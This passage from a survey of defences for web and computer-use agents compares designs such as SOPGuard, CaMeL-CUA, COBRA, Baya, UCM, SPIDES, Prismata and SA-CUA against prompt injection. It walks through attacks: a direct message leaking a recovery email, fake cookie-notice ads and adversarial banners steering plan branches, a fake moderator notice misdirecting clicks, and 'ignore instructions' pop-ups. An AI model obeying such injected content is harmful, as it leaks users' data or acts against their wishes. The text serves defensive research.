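Comparing origins works as a safety rule only if crossing between sites is riskier than staying within one. Zverev and colleagues ran SOPGuard on their own set of 28 linked websites and found a case where crossing was safe and another where staying within one site was not.

In the first, a user wants to know whether a discount on a speaker is genuine. To look up the regular price, the agent has to copy the product's name, which isn't private, from a deals site into a shopping search engine. SOPGuard requested approval 33 times across 25 runs, at least once in every run.

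In the second, a social network user has received a direct message containing an injection that tells the agent to copy the user's private recovery email address into their public profile. The message, the address and the profile all belong to the same origin, so SOPGuard did not request approval, and the address became public in all 25 runs.

The attacker's perfect score comes partly from the test's assumptions. Zverev and colleagues assumed a worst case, in which the attacker chooses what the model does next once it has read an injected instruction. The 25 leaks therefore show that SOPGuard had no rule to stop this attack, but they do not measure how often a real model would follow the injected instruction. The same caution applies to the overall result, in which between 53.2% and 73.2% of 56 attacks succeeded against SOPGuard, depending on the model. Half of those attacks aimed at unauthorised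 actions, such as purchases, which a rule about moving data between sites could not prevent.

The speaker example also makes SOPGuard look more intrusive than it usually was. It averaged 0.22 approval requests per completed task, compared with 1.84 for SPIDES, Zverev and colleagues' own system, which labels individual parts of a page. The larger problem is that SOPGuard prompts the user about the wrong thing, in this case a product name and not the recovery email.

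Changing the list of trusted origins wouldn't fix this, because an origin identifies where the browser got the content, not who wrote it. Nikolić and colleagues treat content as untrusted whenever the page's owner can't vouch for it, regardless of its origin. That includes other sellers' listings that a shop displays as part of its own page.

The table compares how the three designs would affect four attacks on the laptop agent. The last column covers Chrome's origin sets in their full form, without the critic or the confirmations.

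| Attack | SOPGuard | CELLMATE | Agent Origin Sets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| An advertisement in an iframe sends the agent to the user's bank | No check until the agent types text from another site | Blocks the bank, which isn't part of the task | Hide the advertisement and refuse the bank |
| A forum post makes the agent paste in details of the order | Asks the user | Allows it if the task includes posting there | Allow it if the task includes both sites |
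| A review makes the agent post the saved card number as a reply | Allows it | Blocks it unless the task includes replying | Allow it |
| A false review makes the agent buy a worse laptop | Allows it | Allows it within the spending limit | Allow it |

Origin rules are most useful against the advertisement. They can keep a hijacked agent away from the user's bank, inbox and medical records while it is shopping, even if the injection goes undetected. This matters because a browser is usually logged in to many sites unrelated to the current task.

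They can't protect the card number from the review, because both come from the shop's origin, and a rule that blocked all typing on the shop's site would also prevent the order. CELLMATE can stop that reply because it distinguishes between actions within a site. None of the three can stop the agent from buying the worse laptop, because the agent is on the right site and places an order the user has allowed. To catch that, a system would have to detect that the choice of laptop came from a customer's review.

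## Can an agent plan a whole task before it looks at the screen?

If a model finishes its plan before the browser opens a shop's page, a review on that page can't add a step to the plan. CaMeL works this way with typed tools. It is harder to see how this could work with a mouse and keyboard, because the planner would have to decide what to click without seeing the screen.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to computer use in a system called CaMeL-CUA (for computer-use agent), which relies on screens being broadly predictable. A plan can't specify in advance where a shop's website puts its search box, but it can assume there is one and allow for a cookie notice covering it or a browser that isn't open yet.

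### A program with a branch for each likely screen

The planner receives the user's request, a list of functions and some general advice on finding a way around websites and applications. From these it writes one program for the whole task. An interpreter runs the program, and whenever a step depends on the screen, it calls a quarantined vision model, which sees the screen but can't change the program. For the laptop, a shortened plan with simplified function names might look like this:

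```
screen = describe("What is open on the screen?")
if verify(screen, "The shop's website is open") != OK:
    open_site("shop.example")

screen = describe("Is anything covering the page?")
if verify(screen, "A cookie notice is visible") == OK:
    click(find("the button that accepts cookies"))

click(find("the shop's search box"))
type_text("laptop\n")
click(find("the laptop with the best customer reviews"))

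screen = describe("What does this page sell?")
if verify(screen, "This is a product page for a laptop") == OK:
    click(find("the Buy now button"))
else:
    report_failure()
```

Each stage has three steps. First, the vision model describes the screen. Then `verify` gives a language model that description and a prediction the planner wrote in advance. The language model always gets the same instructions, to compare the two texts and answer OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The interpreter uses the answer to choose a branch. Finally, `find` turns a phrase such as "the Buy now button" into coordinates, and the program clicks there.

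The planner never learns any of these answers, so CaMeL-CUA keeps the control-flow integrity that CaMeL provides for typed tools.

The planner can't react to surprises, so it has to prepare for them. Real plans try several descriptions of the same button, look for it in both the screenshot and the accessibility tree, and check after each click whether the screen has changed. This makes the plans long. Foerster and colleagues compared CaMeL's plans for AgentDojo, where tools are typed, with plans for OSWorld, a benchmark of tasks in real desktop applications and a browser. These are averages per plan:

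| | AgentDojo | OSWorld, basic prompt | OSWorld, CaMeL-CUA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 51.8 | 71.6 | 213.3 |
| Tool calls | 4.9 | 19.8 | 41.1 |
| Branches | 3.7 | 11.3 | 39.7 |
| Branches that depend on a quarantined model's output | 1.9 | 7.9 | 24.2 |

Roughly half the steps in a CaMeL-CUA plan are fallbacks that don't run on any given attempt, but they are still worth having. On 60 tasks, CaMeL-CUA solved 35 within three attempts, compared with 11 for the basic prompt, which doesn't teach the describe-verify-act routine.

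One OSWorld task shows how hard it is to plan without seeing the screen. The request is to "browse the natural products database", and the browser is already open at drugs.com, which has such a database several clicks away. GPT-5's plan first checked whether a website was open and tried that site's own search box. Gemini 3 Pro's plan had fewer branches and soon searched for other databases the model knew from training. When nine planners tried the same 17 tasks, GPT-5 solved 12 within five attempts and the two weakest planners solved four. The choice of vision model mattered much less. On the set of 60 tasks, three very different vision models solved 39, 40 and 41.

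### The 57% figure

Foerster and colleagues report that CaMeL-CUA retains up to 57% of the performance of frontier models. They first ran Claude Sonnet 4.5 without any defence, once per task and for at most 15 steps. It solved 109 of the tasks that OSWorld can score automatically. They then ran CaMeL-CUA on those 109 tasks, with Claude as the vision model, and gave it five attempts at each. It solved 62 (56.9%) at least once, and 31 (28.4%) on a single attempt.

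The single-attempt figure better reflects what a user would get. OSWorld has scripts that check which of five attempts succeeded, but an ordinary computer doesn't, and an agent that orders the wrong laptop can't simply start again.

The choice of tasks also affects the result, in both directions. The undefended agent scores 100% on this set by construction, even though it may have solved some tasks by luck, and the set leaves out any tasks that only CaMeL-CUA could solve. But the 15-step limit reduced the number of tasks the undefended agent could solve. It scored 37.7% on the whole benchmark, compared with a published 58.1% with 50 steps.

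Results on all of OSWorld exist for UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a small open model, but not for Claude. With UI-TARS as its vision model, CaMeL-CUA solved 15.0% of 339 tasks on a single attempt, while UI-TARS alone solved 17.7% (60 tasks). The loss is small, but CaMeL-CUA also had a frontier model to write its plans. The paper claims that the design improves small models by up to 19%, but this compares three attempts by CaMeL-CUA with one by UI-TARS alone. It also includes 30 tasks that OSWorld can't score and treats as solved by default, which brings the totals to 29.0% for CaMeL-CUA and 24.4% for UI-TARS.

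An agent can plan a whole task before it looks at the screen, but these results suggest that a strong agent loses substantial performance by doing so. Better planners should recover part of that loss, because the planner is the limiting factor. Some of it may remain, since some tasks can't be planned without information that appears only on the screen. CaMeL-CUA has since become a reference point for other designs, and Seip and colleagues adapted it as a baseline for theirs.

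Writing the whole plan at once is fairly cheap. CaMeL-CUA used 1.88 times as many tokens as the undefended agent. Foerster and colleagues also built a version on FIDES, which plans one step at a time, and it used 29.6 times as many because the planner rereads the full history at every step. For 17 tasks with up to five attempts each, whole plans cost $5.40 and step-by-step planning cost $76.07, not counting the vision model, which ran locally. The two versions solved similar numbers of tasks.

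The step-by-step planner also has to see the yes/no answers. It could reconstruct all of a hidden text by asking enough questions about it, so the system limits the number of steps and how often the planner may reuse each variable.

### Branch steering

A fixed program still takes its values from the screen. In CaMeL-CUA, the average plan has 24 branches that depend on a quarantined model's output, and an attacker who controls part of the page can influence that output. Foerster and colleagues call this branch steering. The agent still runs only steps that the planner wrote, but the attacker can influence which steps run and what they act on.

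The main demonstration uses an advertisement drawn to look like a cookie notice. Almost every browsing plan includes a step that looks for a cookie notice and accepts it, so the attacker doesn't need to know much about the user's task. The vision model finds the fake notice, the program clicks on it as planned, and the agent arrives at the attacker's website. The trick can also work on a later page, because each call to `find` searches whatever is on the screen at that moment and has no record of which site the agent should be on.

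Policies written for typed tools don't carry over to clicks, so Foerster and colleagues tried two checks based on redundancy, in which a second model reviews what the vision model found:

- The first check compares the proposed click with the page's structure. It can recognise a standard banner because the page marks the surrounding frame as an advertisement. Some formats let the advertiser supply the banner's HTML, however, and then the fake notice replaces that mark with one that describes a cookie notice.
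- The second check gives the screenshot and the vision model's answer to a model from another company. The fake notice is visibly inside an advertisement, but it was hard to get the model to object to fake notices without also objecting to real ones.

The first check flagged the standard banner in six of ten runs, and the second flagged the HTML banner in five of ten. The first also raised false alarms on four of 17 harmless tasks and the second on three, mostly because they flagged a genuine cookie notice as fake.

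A second attack altered a banner's pixels so that the vision model, when asked to find the natural products database, chose a particular drug instead, with the explanation that the drug was a natural product. The answer sounded reasonable and the click landed outside the banner, so there was no obvious reason for either check to reject it. This attack is harder to carry out because it requires access to the vision model's parameters. Both attacks exploit the fact that the attacker has also influenced what the second model reads, which makes that model's agreement weak evidence.

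The program limits what an attacker can achieve. An attacker can send the agent to another website with one misleading answer. Diverting a bank transfer requires a plan that already includes a transfer, and at least two false answers that fit together. Stealing data requires a plan that both reads something and sends something. The laptop task favours the attacker because the plan already ends in a purchase, and the line that looks for "the laptop with the best customer reviews" leaves the choice of laptop to a model that reads those reviews.

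*Secure-CUA* (2026) describes an attack that doesn't need a second branch. The user asks CaMeL-CUA to upvote a forum post, and the attacker wants it to downvote a different one. In a fake moderator's notice, the attacker claims that the voting buttons have been rearranged. The program still requests the upvote button's coordinates and clicks on the ones it receives, but these can belong to the wrong button. The failure is in grounding, the step that turns an intended action into a place on the screen.

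*Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) presents a 101-task benchmark for measuring the problem. On the attacks that ordinary agents could also run, the plain two-model design failed 89.5% of the time, compared with 94.4% for a standard agent that reads the screen before each action. Both used UI-TARS-1.5-7B to read the screen, and a stronger vision model might do better. The benchmark also seems to measure more than branch steering, because the two-model agent failed 89% of a small group of cases meant to introduce an action outside the plan. Control-flow integrity should prevent such actions. The most likely explanation is that a planned click can trigger an unplanned request.

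Before the agent sees any page, COBRA's planner lists the websites, tools and values that each branch of the program may use. While the program runs, a modified version of CELLMATE checks the browser's outgoing requests against the list for the current branch. If the plan needs a sensitive value, such as an account number, that neither the user nor an approved source has supplied, COBRA asks the user for it during planning. COBRA also writes five plans and merges them into one program, so it can use the extra plans without a script to choose the best one.

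COBRA stopped all 199 attack cases and kept 97% of the plain two-model agent's success on harmless tasks. The attack result is less informative than it looks, because the benchmark counts an attack as successful when the action breaks the limits on the current branch, which are the limits COBRA enforces. In the laptop example, COBRA leaves the same gap as CELLMATE's spending limit, because a misleading review can still determine which of the permitted laptops the agent buys.

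### Programs that don't click

COBRA needs a description of each website's operations if it is to control more than which sites the agent contacts. With such a description, an agent could call the operations directly and have no need for a vision model to find buttons. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) argue for this in *Position: Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm*. They want every website to have a trusted interface of typed operations, with documented inputs, outputs and effects. A model writes a program over those operations before it sees any live content, and an interpreter then runs it. The laptop plan becomes much shorter:

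```
laptops = shop.search_products("laptop")
in_stock = [x for x in laptops if x.in_stock]
best = max(in_stock, key=lambda x: x.rating)
shop.place_order(best.sku, quantity=1)
```

Here the program compares the shop's numerical ratings and no model reads the reviews, so an instruction hidden in a review has no effect. Fake five-star ratings would still mislead the program, but they would also mislead a human shopper or any ordinary program, and Piet and colleagues leave that problem aside.

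The protection comes from finishing the program before the agent reads any untrusted data. The interface alone wouldn't be enough, because an ordinary agent that calls a typed operation to get reviews still reads them before choosing its next call, and an injection in them can still make it add something to the basket.

To see how many tasks fit this pattern, six annotators reviewed the 860 tasks in WebArena, a benchmark built on working copies of sites such as a shop, a forum and GitLab. They judged that a fixed program could carry out 81% of them with no language model at run time. The other 19% would need a quarantined model for steps such as judging whether a review is negative, and an attacker could influence those judgements. No task required the agent to take new instructions from a page.

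This is an upper bound, because the annotators didn't run an agent and assumed that every site had a complete interface. In fact, WebArena's forum offers 16 operations, which cover 33% of its tasks. The benchmark's tasks are also more clearly defined than some real requests, such as "read my emails and do everything they ask".

### Baya

Chow, Zhu and colleagues turned the proposal into a working agent called Baya in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026), building the missing interfaces by hand for four WebArena sites. They wrapped a site's own operations where suitable ones existed. For other actions, such as voting on the forum, they wrote browser scripts that perform the clicks and presented each script to the planner as another typed operation.

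Each operation comes with a contract that states its inputs and outputs, what must happen before the call, what the call changes and which errors it can return. Much of the work is finding rules that the site's documentation leaves out. For example, the shop's documentation calls product options optional, but adding a shirt to the basket fails without a size and colour.

Baya then carries out each task in two phases. First, a coding agent writes a Python program and a set of tests in a sandbox with no access to the website or the rest of the internet. The tests use made-up site responses to check that the program handles an empty result or a failed request. In the second phase, a separate process runs the program on the live site.

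Programs written before the planner sees the website often fail, and showing it the page to explain the failure could let an injection into the next version of the program. Baya instead gives the planner its old program and a restricted error message, for example that "category" isn't a valid search filter, and lets it rewrite the program up to three times. The message may include the name of a missing field or the number of results, but not a product description, a username or any other content from the site.

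That rule works only if the interface keeps untrusted text out of its error messages. Real servers often repeat part of a request in them, and the request may contain text from a review. Baya relies on whoever builds the interface to remove such text, and Chow and colleagues treat an operation that leaks it as outside their threat model. An attacker who can make a call fail might also cause a rewrite, but could not supply any text for it.

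Chow and colleagues tested Baya on 581 tasks from a corrected version of WebArena, with three models. They compared it with an agent that used only the browser and with one that could use both the browser and Baya's interfaces. These are averages:

| | Tasks completed | Cost per task | Time per task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baya | 77.8% | $0.70 | 327 seconds |
| Browser and interfaces | 66.7% | $0.34 | 87 seconds |
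| Browser only | 55.1% | $0.16 | 60 seconds |

Defended agents rarely complete more tasks than undefended ones. The typed interfaces explain part of the advantage, since they also helped the second agent. Baya's models also worked inside commercial coding tools such as Claude Code and used about twice as many tokens as the second agent, which was limited to 30 steps, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of planning first.

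Baya's lead also varied, at 22.9 percentage points with Claude Sonnet 4.6 but only 2.4 with GPT-5.6 Luna. On the shop's administration site, two of the three models did better with the browser and interfaces together. Some jobs are easier on the page. Reordering an item takes one click there, whereas the shop's own operations require the program to find the old order, create a basket, add the item, fill in the addresses and submit the new order.

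No attack succeeded against Baya in 84 test cases from WASP. The other two agents began to follow the injection in 16.2% and 25.5% of cases, but the attacker's goal was fully achieved in only one of the twelve combinations of agent, model and site, and then in 5.6% of cases. WASP therefore leaves little room for Baya to prevent more harm than the other agents, and the stronger argument for it is again its structure. In 98.2% of 627 runs, no language model saw any content from the website while the program was running. Security did reduce task completion in these tests. On the forum, with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Baya completed 61.1% of the users' tasks, compared with 91.7% for the agent with browser and interfaces, and neither followed an injection.

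### Who builds the interfaces

Baya's costs don't include the work of building its interfaces or updating them when a site changes. Piet and colleagues would like websites to publish the interfaces, much as CELLMATE relies on websites to publish sitemaps. Otherwise the agent's developer has to write one for each site.

Having a model generate the interfaces would save labour, but the model would have to explore the live site, including its reviews. An injection could then end up in the interface. An operation described as only fetching reviews might also send data to an attacker, and every later program that used it would have the same flaw. Piet and colleagues suggest building the interface from the site's source code or from recorded test accounts, checking automatically that each operation does only what its contract allows, and having a person review the result. They consider it an open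 problem to do this for many sites and keep the interfaces working through updates.

Programs also recover from mistakes less well than agents that look at the screen as they work. If the user asks for "furnture", a compiled program may search for exactly that, find nothing and stop, while an ordinary agent would correct the spelling. Piet and colleagues accept that ordinary agents remain better for open-ended exploration, for sites whose structure changes often and for tasks that span many sites nobody has prepared. They recommend that a program that fails unexpectedly stop or ask the user before handing over to an agent that reads the page, and that this agent have fewer permissions. Desktop applications that can be operated only through the screen are harder still, because they have no web requests to wrap.

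## How can the parts of a page or screen be labelled as trusted or untrusted?

Typed interfaces let an agent shop without looking at the page, but someone has to build one for every site. If the agent looks at the page, the system has to separate trusted parts, such as the "Buy now" button, from untrusted parts, such as the review next to it, before the planner reads either. The usual method is masking, which replaces the untrusted parts with placeholders and leaves the rest visible.

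Masking depends on labels, which can be wrong in two ways. If the labeller marks a review as trusted, any injection in the review reaches the planner and can influence what the agent does next. If it marks the "Buy now" button as untrusted, the agent may be unable to complete the order, but an attacker gains no control over the agent. Existing designs differ in who supplies the labels and in whether they treat unlabelled content as trusted or untrusted.

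### Labels from the site's operator

The shop's developers know which parts of their pages display text from customers. Nikolić and colleagues ask them to mark those parts with a single HTML attribute, `data-untrusted="true"`. Their system, Untrusted Content Masking (UCM), runs a script that replaces each marked element with a placeholder such as "id: review-text:3". The script also watches for new elements, so it can mask reviews that load later. The agent works from screenshots, which also show the placeholders.

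Marking untrusted regions takes fairly little work because developers can use CSS selectors, which are patterns that match every element of one kind. The selector `.review-text`, for example, matches every element with that class name, however many reviews the page has. When Nikolić and colleagues labelled GitLab, Booking.com and Reddit by hand, 15 to 30 selectors per site covered all the untrusted regions.

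UCM's attribute records only integrity, so the planner can still see the saved card number. SPIDES, the system that Zverev and colleagues built, has a second attribute for confidentiality. On the laptop page, its annotations might look roughly like this:

```
<main data-ifc-integrity="trusted">
  <h1>Aurora 14 laptop, £899</h1>
  <button>Buy now</button>
  <p data-ifc-readers="user, shop.example">Saved card ending 4471</p>
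  <p>Review:
    <span data-ifc-integrity="untrusted">quiet, fast, great screen</span>
  </p>
</main>
```

The integrity attribute records whether the operator can vouch for the content, and the readers attribute lists the people and origins that may read it. An element with no annotation inherits the label of its closest annotated ancestor, so the heading and the button inherit the trusted label from `<main>`. If no ancestor is annotated, SPIDES treats the element as trusted and public.

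SPIDES carries these labels over to the accessibility snapshot, the text version of the page that the agent reads. At the start of a task, the planner would receive something like this:

```
- heading "Aurora 14 laptop, £899" [ref=e1]
- button "Buy now" [ref=e2]
- paragraph "[var_1]" [ref=e3]
- paragraph "Review: [var_2]" [ref=e4]
```

As in FIDES, the system hides anything that would make the conversation's label more restrictive. If I is the integrity label and R is the set of permitted readers, SPIDES hides an element when:

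(I of conversation = trusted and I of element = untrusted) or R of conversation ⊈ R of element

The conversation starts out trusted and readable by anyone. Adding the review would make it untrusted, and adding the card number would limit its readers to the user and the shop, so SPIDES replaces both with variables. If the planner needs the card number, it can open that variable, and from then on only the user and the shop may read the conversation. The review stays hidden because the conversation is still trusted.

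Both designs assume that the operator is honest. A phishing site could label its own instructions as trusted, so SPIDES has the user keep a list of trusted origins and treats everything from other origins as untrusted, however it is labelled. An advertisement in an iframe is therefore also untrusted, unless the advertiser's origin is on the list. Nikolić and colleagues suggest a similar list for UCM and cite an estimate that 3,000 domains account for half of all internet traffic.

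Operators may not label everything. UCM and SPIDES both treat unmarked content on a listed site as trusted. If the shop adds a box for customers' questions and nobody annotates it, the planner will read the questions. In SPIDES, a card number without an annotation would also count as public.

Nikolić and colleagues tested how much harm one missing label can do. They strengthened WASP's attacks on GitLab and changed the user's task so that the agent had to use an issue description that contained the injection. With correct labels, no attack succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4. When they left the issue description unmasked, 6% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8% for an agent whose prompt warned about injections and 17% for an agent with no defence. With only 12 attack goals, the difference between 6% and 8% means little, so the missing label left the agent about as vulnerable as one protected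 only by a warning.

When the labels are right, masking seems to reduce agents' success only slightly, if at all, on tasks that don't need the hidden content. Nikolić and colleagues built ten websites with 50 such tasks, and UCM's agents completed as many of them as undefended agents did. About 15% of all the tasks on these sites became cheaper to run, probably because masking removed clutter.

The researchers supplied the labels in all of these tests. A proxy added them to a working copy of GitLab, and Zverev and colleagues built their 28 websites with the correct label on every element. It is unknown whether commercial sites would do the same work. Nikolić and colleagues are hopeful because OpenAI already asks site owners to add accessibility tags that help ChatGPT Atlas use their pages. But a shop gains sales when those tags help an agent find the "Buy now" button, and it has less to gain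 from labelling its reviews as untrusted.

### Labels inferred from a page without its text

If the operator supplies no labels, a language model can try to infer them. The difficulty is that a model that reads the page to find untrusted content also reads any injections in it. Nikolić and colleagues therefore remove the text first and keep the page's structure. A review might reach the labeller in this form:

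```
<div class="review-card">
  <p class="review-text">[text:length:25]</p>
</div>
```

The class names suggest that this is a review, and an attacker who can only post text cannot change them. The labeller, Claude Sonnet 4.5, also gets a short description of the site, for example that property owners write the listings on Booking.com. It returns a list of CSS selectors for untrusted content, then gets further prompts to look for any it missed.

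Nikolić and colleagues compared the results with their own labels on three sites. The percentages below are shares of all the kinds of element that the model, the researchers or both marked as untrusted:

| Site | Marked by both | Marked only by the model | Marked only by the researchers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Booking.com | 78.4 | 15.8 | 5.8 |
| Reddit | 99.3 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| GitLab | 72.4 | 19.2 | 8.5 |

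The last column shows the dangerous mistakes, which would leave untrusted content visible. It understates how often they happen, because the total includes trusted elements that the model masked unnecessarily. The model missed about 7% of the kinds of element that the researchers considered untrusted on Booking.com, and 10.5% on GitLab.

The scoring was also lenient, because it counted a match if the model marked an element directly inside or around the one the researchers had marked. Nikolić and colleagues argue that masking either element hides the same content. That is true if the inner element contains all the text, but if the model marks only one paragraph of a longer post, the rest stays visible.

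Some of the errors come from uninformative code. Many class names on Booking.com are strings such as `ss133neaa`, so the labeller has to rely on the page's layout and the few meaningful names. Removing the text protects the labeller from manipulation but also removes evidence that would help it label the page correctly, such as the heading "Customer reviews".

UCM shows everything the selectors don't match, so each kind of element they miss gives an attacker somewhere to post. Inferred labels could still reduce successful attacks on sites whose operators do nothing, but UCM's security guarantee requires every element to be labelled correctly.

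### Prismata and the path to a control

Prismata, the system described by Villa and colleagues, also works without the operator's help, but it lets the labelling model read some of the page's text. It reveals the text in a fixed order, so that an attacker's words usually arrive too late to affect the decision. Here is a simplified DOM for the laptop shop:

```
page
├─ header
│  └─ link "Account settings"
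├─ product-details
│  └─ button "Buy now"
└─ customer-reviews
   └─ review-card
      ├─ text of the review
      └─ button "Reply"
```

Villa and colleagues define a control's critical path as the chain of elements from the top of the tree to that control. The path for "Buy now" goes through the page and the product details to the button, and does not include the review.

For each control, a component called the action gate gives a language model the user's task and the control's critical path, but nothing else from the page. The model decides whether the task needs the control. For example, an agent ordering a laptop needs "Buy now" but not "Account settings".

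A second component, Biba parsing, named after Biba's strict rule, works out who supplied each part of the page: the site's developers, its users, a hosted party such as a marketplace seller, or an outside party such as an advertiser. It works down the tree from the top. At each element, the model sees that element and the ones above it, but not its children or siblings. Prismata fixes the label before it reveals the next level, and no element can be more trusted than its parent. When the model reaches `customer-reviews`, it labels the container as user content, and everything inside gets the same label without the model reading it.

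Each of the two components assigns a permission to the control, and the more restrictive permission applies. Another model, which sees only the user's request, decides which kinds of content the task needs. Cancelling a subscription doesn't require reviews, so Prismata removes all of them. If the user asks for the best-reviewed laptop, Prismata leaves the reviews readable but stops the agent from using any control inside them. Ordinary software applies these decisions to the accessibility tree the agent receives, and rejects any click on an element the agent may not use.

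The protection depends on where the injection is in relation to the control that the attacker wants the agent to use. Villa and colleagues distinguish three cases:

- **The injection is not on the control's path.** A review tells the agent to open "Account settings". The action gate receives the same input for that link whether or not the review exists, so the review can't influence its decision.
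- **The injection is on the path, but a structural clue comes first.** A button for messaging another user is inside that user's profile, below a display name that the attacker chose. The display name might mislead the action gate. But the profile's container has the class `user-profile`, so Biba parsing restricts everything inside it before reading the name.
- **The injection is on the path and no clue comes before it.** Both components may read the attacker's text before they decide. They may still decide correctly, but the design can't guarantee it. Any damage is limited to controls whose paths contain the injection.

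Even when the attacker's text can't influence the label, the model can still make an ordinary mistake, so the argument rules out manipulation of the labeller but not incorrect labels.

To find out how common each case is, Villa and colleagues took one page from each of 2,832 popular domains and the same number of pages from Mind2Web, a collection of recorded browsing tasks. (Elsewhere they say the survey covered over 1,500 sites, without explaining the difference.) Language models identified 90,408 pieces of untrusted content on these pages. Only 1,086 (1.2%) were on the path to something the agent could click or fill in, and 94 of those (about 0.1% of the total) had no earlier clue.

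Links accounted for 79 of the 94 unprotected cases. Villa and colleagues consider ordinary links low-risk because, on a well-built site, following an internal link opens a page without changing anything in the user's account. Excluding all links leaves 15 unprotected cases, or 0.017%.

These percentages are small partly because nearly 99% of the untrusted content had no control below it. Where there was a control, 8.7% of cases lacked a clue. Attackers can choose where to post, so one suitable gap on the target site may be enough. Language models did the labelling for the survey, so the count leaves out any untrusted content they missed.

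Villa and colleagues tested Prismata on WebArena with GPT-5.4 mini and three kinds of malicious pop-up. One offered a shortcut for the user's task, one claimed that the task was already complete, and one told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. An attack succeeded if the agent interacted with the pop-up. These are average percentages over three runs:

| Pop-up | Attack success without Prismata | With Prismata | Tasks completed under attack without Prismata | With Prismata |
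| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Shortcut | 63.9 | 2.1 | 11.2 | 24.4 |
| Fake completion | 92.5 | 0.0 | 2.3 | 24.8 |
| Ignore instructions | 100.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 19.9 |
| Average | 85.5 | 0.7 | 4.5 | 23.0 |

When there was no attack, Prismata reduced the share of tasks the agent completed from 29.9% to 26.6%, a drop of about one-ninth. On a smaller set of tasks, Villa and colleagues also tried attacks that adapted over several rounds, and Prismata blocked all of them.

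The results are good evidence that Prismata can remove malicious pop-ups, but they show much less about injections in content that the agent needs for its task. When the user asks for the best-reviewed laptop, the agent reads the reviews, so its planner is exposed to untrusted text, unlike the planner in UCM. Prismata should stop a review from making the agent open the account settings, but a review can still lead it to press "Buy now" for the wrong laptop. Villa and colleagues exclude such attacks because they stay within the permissions the task requires.

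In a separate test of the labels themselves, Villa and colleagues compared six models' labels with those of an expert, who spent about an hour on each of 20 WebArena pages. For every model, the expert's labels also allowed at least 93% of the elements that the model's labels let the agent see. The most cautious model, GPT-5.4 nano, reached 98.7%, but it hid about 17% of the elements that the expert would have shown. The pages contained no attacks. Villa and colleagues acknowledge that averages like these can hide the one wrong label that an attacker needs.

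This labelling takes many model calls. Prismata can reuse many of its earlier decisions because layouts repeat within a site, but even with this reuse, the cost of a 20-task run rose from $1.11 to $1.62. The time spent on model requests rose about two and a half times, although Prismata sends many of them in parallel.

### Masking everything first

SA-CUA, which Seip and colleagues built for computer-use agents, masks the whole screen by default and uncovers only what a rule marks as trusted. A new box of customers' questions therefore stays hidden if nobody has written a rule for it.

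The rules use the accessibility tree, so they work for desktop programs as well as websites. SA-CUA always shows the browser's toolbar and the menus of desktop programs, because web pages and documents can't write there. It shows content inside a page or document only if a rule or one of a few narrow exceptions allows it.

A language model writes the rules in four steps:

1. The model receives only the site's name and category, and describes who runs the site and where other people can add content.
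2. It receives an accessibility tree with the names and text removed, and proposes rules. A rule might trust everything inside the container `product-actions`, except elements of a certain class.
3. It learns how many elements each rule covers, and revises any that cover too much or nothing at all.
4. It reads the actual text covered by each rule and checks that the site's operator wrote all of it.

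In the last step, the model reads the page's text but can only delete rules. An injection could therefore cause it to keep a bad rule from an earlier step, but not to add a new one.

SA-CUA stores the rules by address pattern, so rules written for one forum thread also apply to others. When the agent opens a page, ordinary software applies the rules and makes three further checks. It drops any rule that would uncover more than half of the page's elements. If text in a trusted element also appears in an untrusted one, it hides both, in case an attacker has made the site repeat their words. Finally, it extends trust from a container only to elements within the container's area on the screen, so a review elsewhere on the page can't become trusted through the `aria-owns` attribute.

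Seip and colleagues classify content as user-generated if anyone other than the site's operator can change what it displays. This is broader than UCM's definition, which depends on whether the page's owner can vouch for the content. The timestamp on a forum post is user-generated because the user chose when to post, but the word "created" in front of it is not. The number of open issues on GitLab is also user-generated, although a number can't contain an instruction. People and models can apply the broader definition consistently, without having to judge how much an attacker could fit into each field.

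Applying the definition strictly would hide many useful details, so SA-CUA makes an exception for text that matches one of 24 patterns, including prices, dates, ratings and file sizes. The exception doesn't apply if neighbouring elements would also become visible, because together they might form a sentence. A seller can't use a price field to hijack the planner with an instruction, but can still enter a false price. This is a weakness because Seip and colleagues themselves argue that a single bit of untrusted information can make an agent take the wrong branch of its plan.

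They tested the labelling on 160 screens from 18 web domains and 13 desktop programs, which they had labelled by hand. For the 115 web screens, they also tested UCM's method of inferring labels. Each method used two different models to write its rules, and the table shows the percentage of elements that each labelled wrongly:

| Mistake | SA-CUA, Qwen3.8-27B | UCM's labeller, Qwen3.8-27B | SA-CUA, GPT-5.6 Luna | UCM's labeller, GPT-5.6 Luna |
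| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted free text left visible | 0.0 | 44.1 | 0.0 | 36.7 |
| Trusted content hidden | 76.9 | 5.2 | 56.3 | 4.7 |

SA-CUA hid all 6,467 untrusted elements that could have contained free text, including those in the desktop programs. This strongly supports starting from a masked screen, but it doesn't prove that the rules will never leak. Elements on the same page often depend on the same rule, and another site could have a structure that the model misinterprets.

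The comparison is probably somewhat unfair to UCM, because Seip and colleagues scored it by their own, broader definition of untrusted content. For example, UCM instructs the model not to mask counts and scores that the platform calculates. This helps explain why UCM's labeller left more than 93% of short untrusted values, such as counts and dates, visible. The difference in definitions explains less of the 44.1%, since both include posts, comments and usernames.

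Nikolić and colleagues found far fewer misses in their own test, but they used a different model on three sites and counted kinds of element instead of individual elements, so the two sets of figures can't be compared directly. Both show that UCM's labeller sometimes leaves untrusted content visible, which its guarantee doesn't allow.

To keep the agent safe, SA-CUA hides most of the trusted content too. The agent can still do many tasks, because they need only a few controls and it can ask the surrounding software to reveal a hidden one, such as a message box. On 42 tasks adapted from WASP, all of which an agent can complete without reading the injection, SA-CUA with Qwen3.8-27B as its planner completed 88.9%, compared with 81.7% for an unprotected agent. The difference between Qwen and GPT-5.6 Luna suggests that stronger models would write less restrictive rules.

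The rules cover only integrity, so SA-CUA may show the planner a saved card number if the shop's own code displays it. Seip and colleagues say that the agent could still disclose confidential information. Of these designs, only SPIDES labels who may read each part of a page.

### Images, canvases and programs without a usable tree

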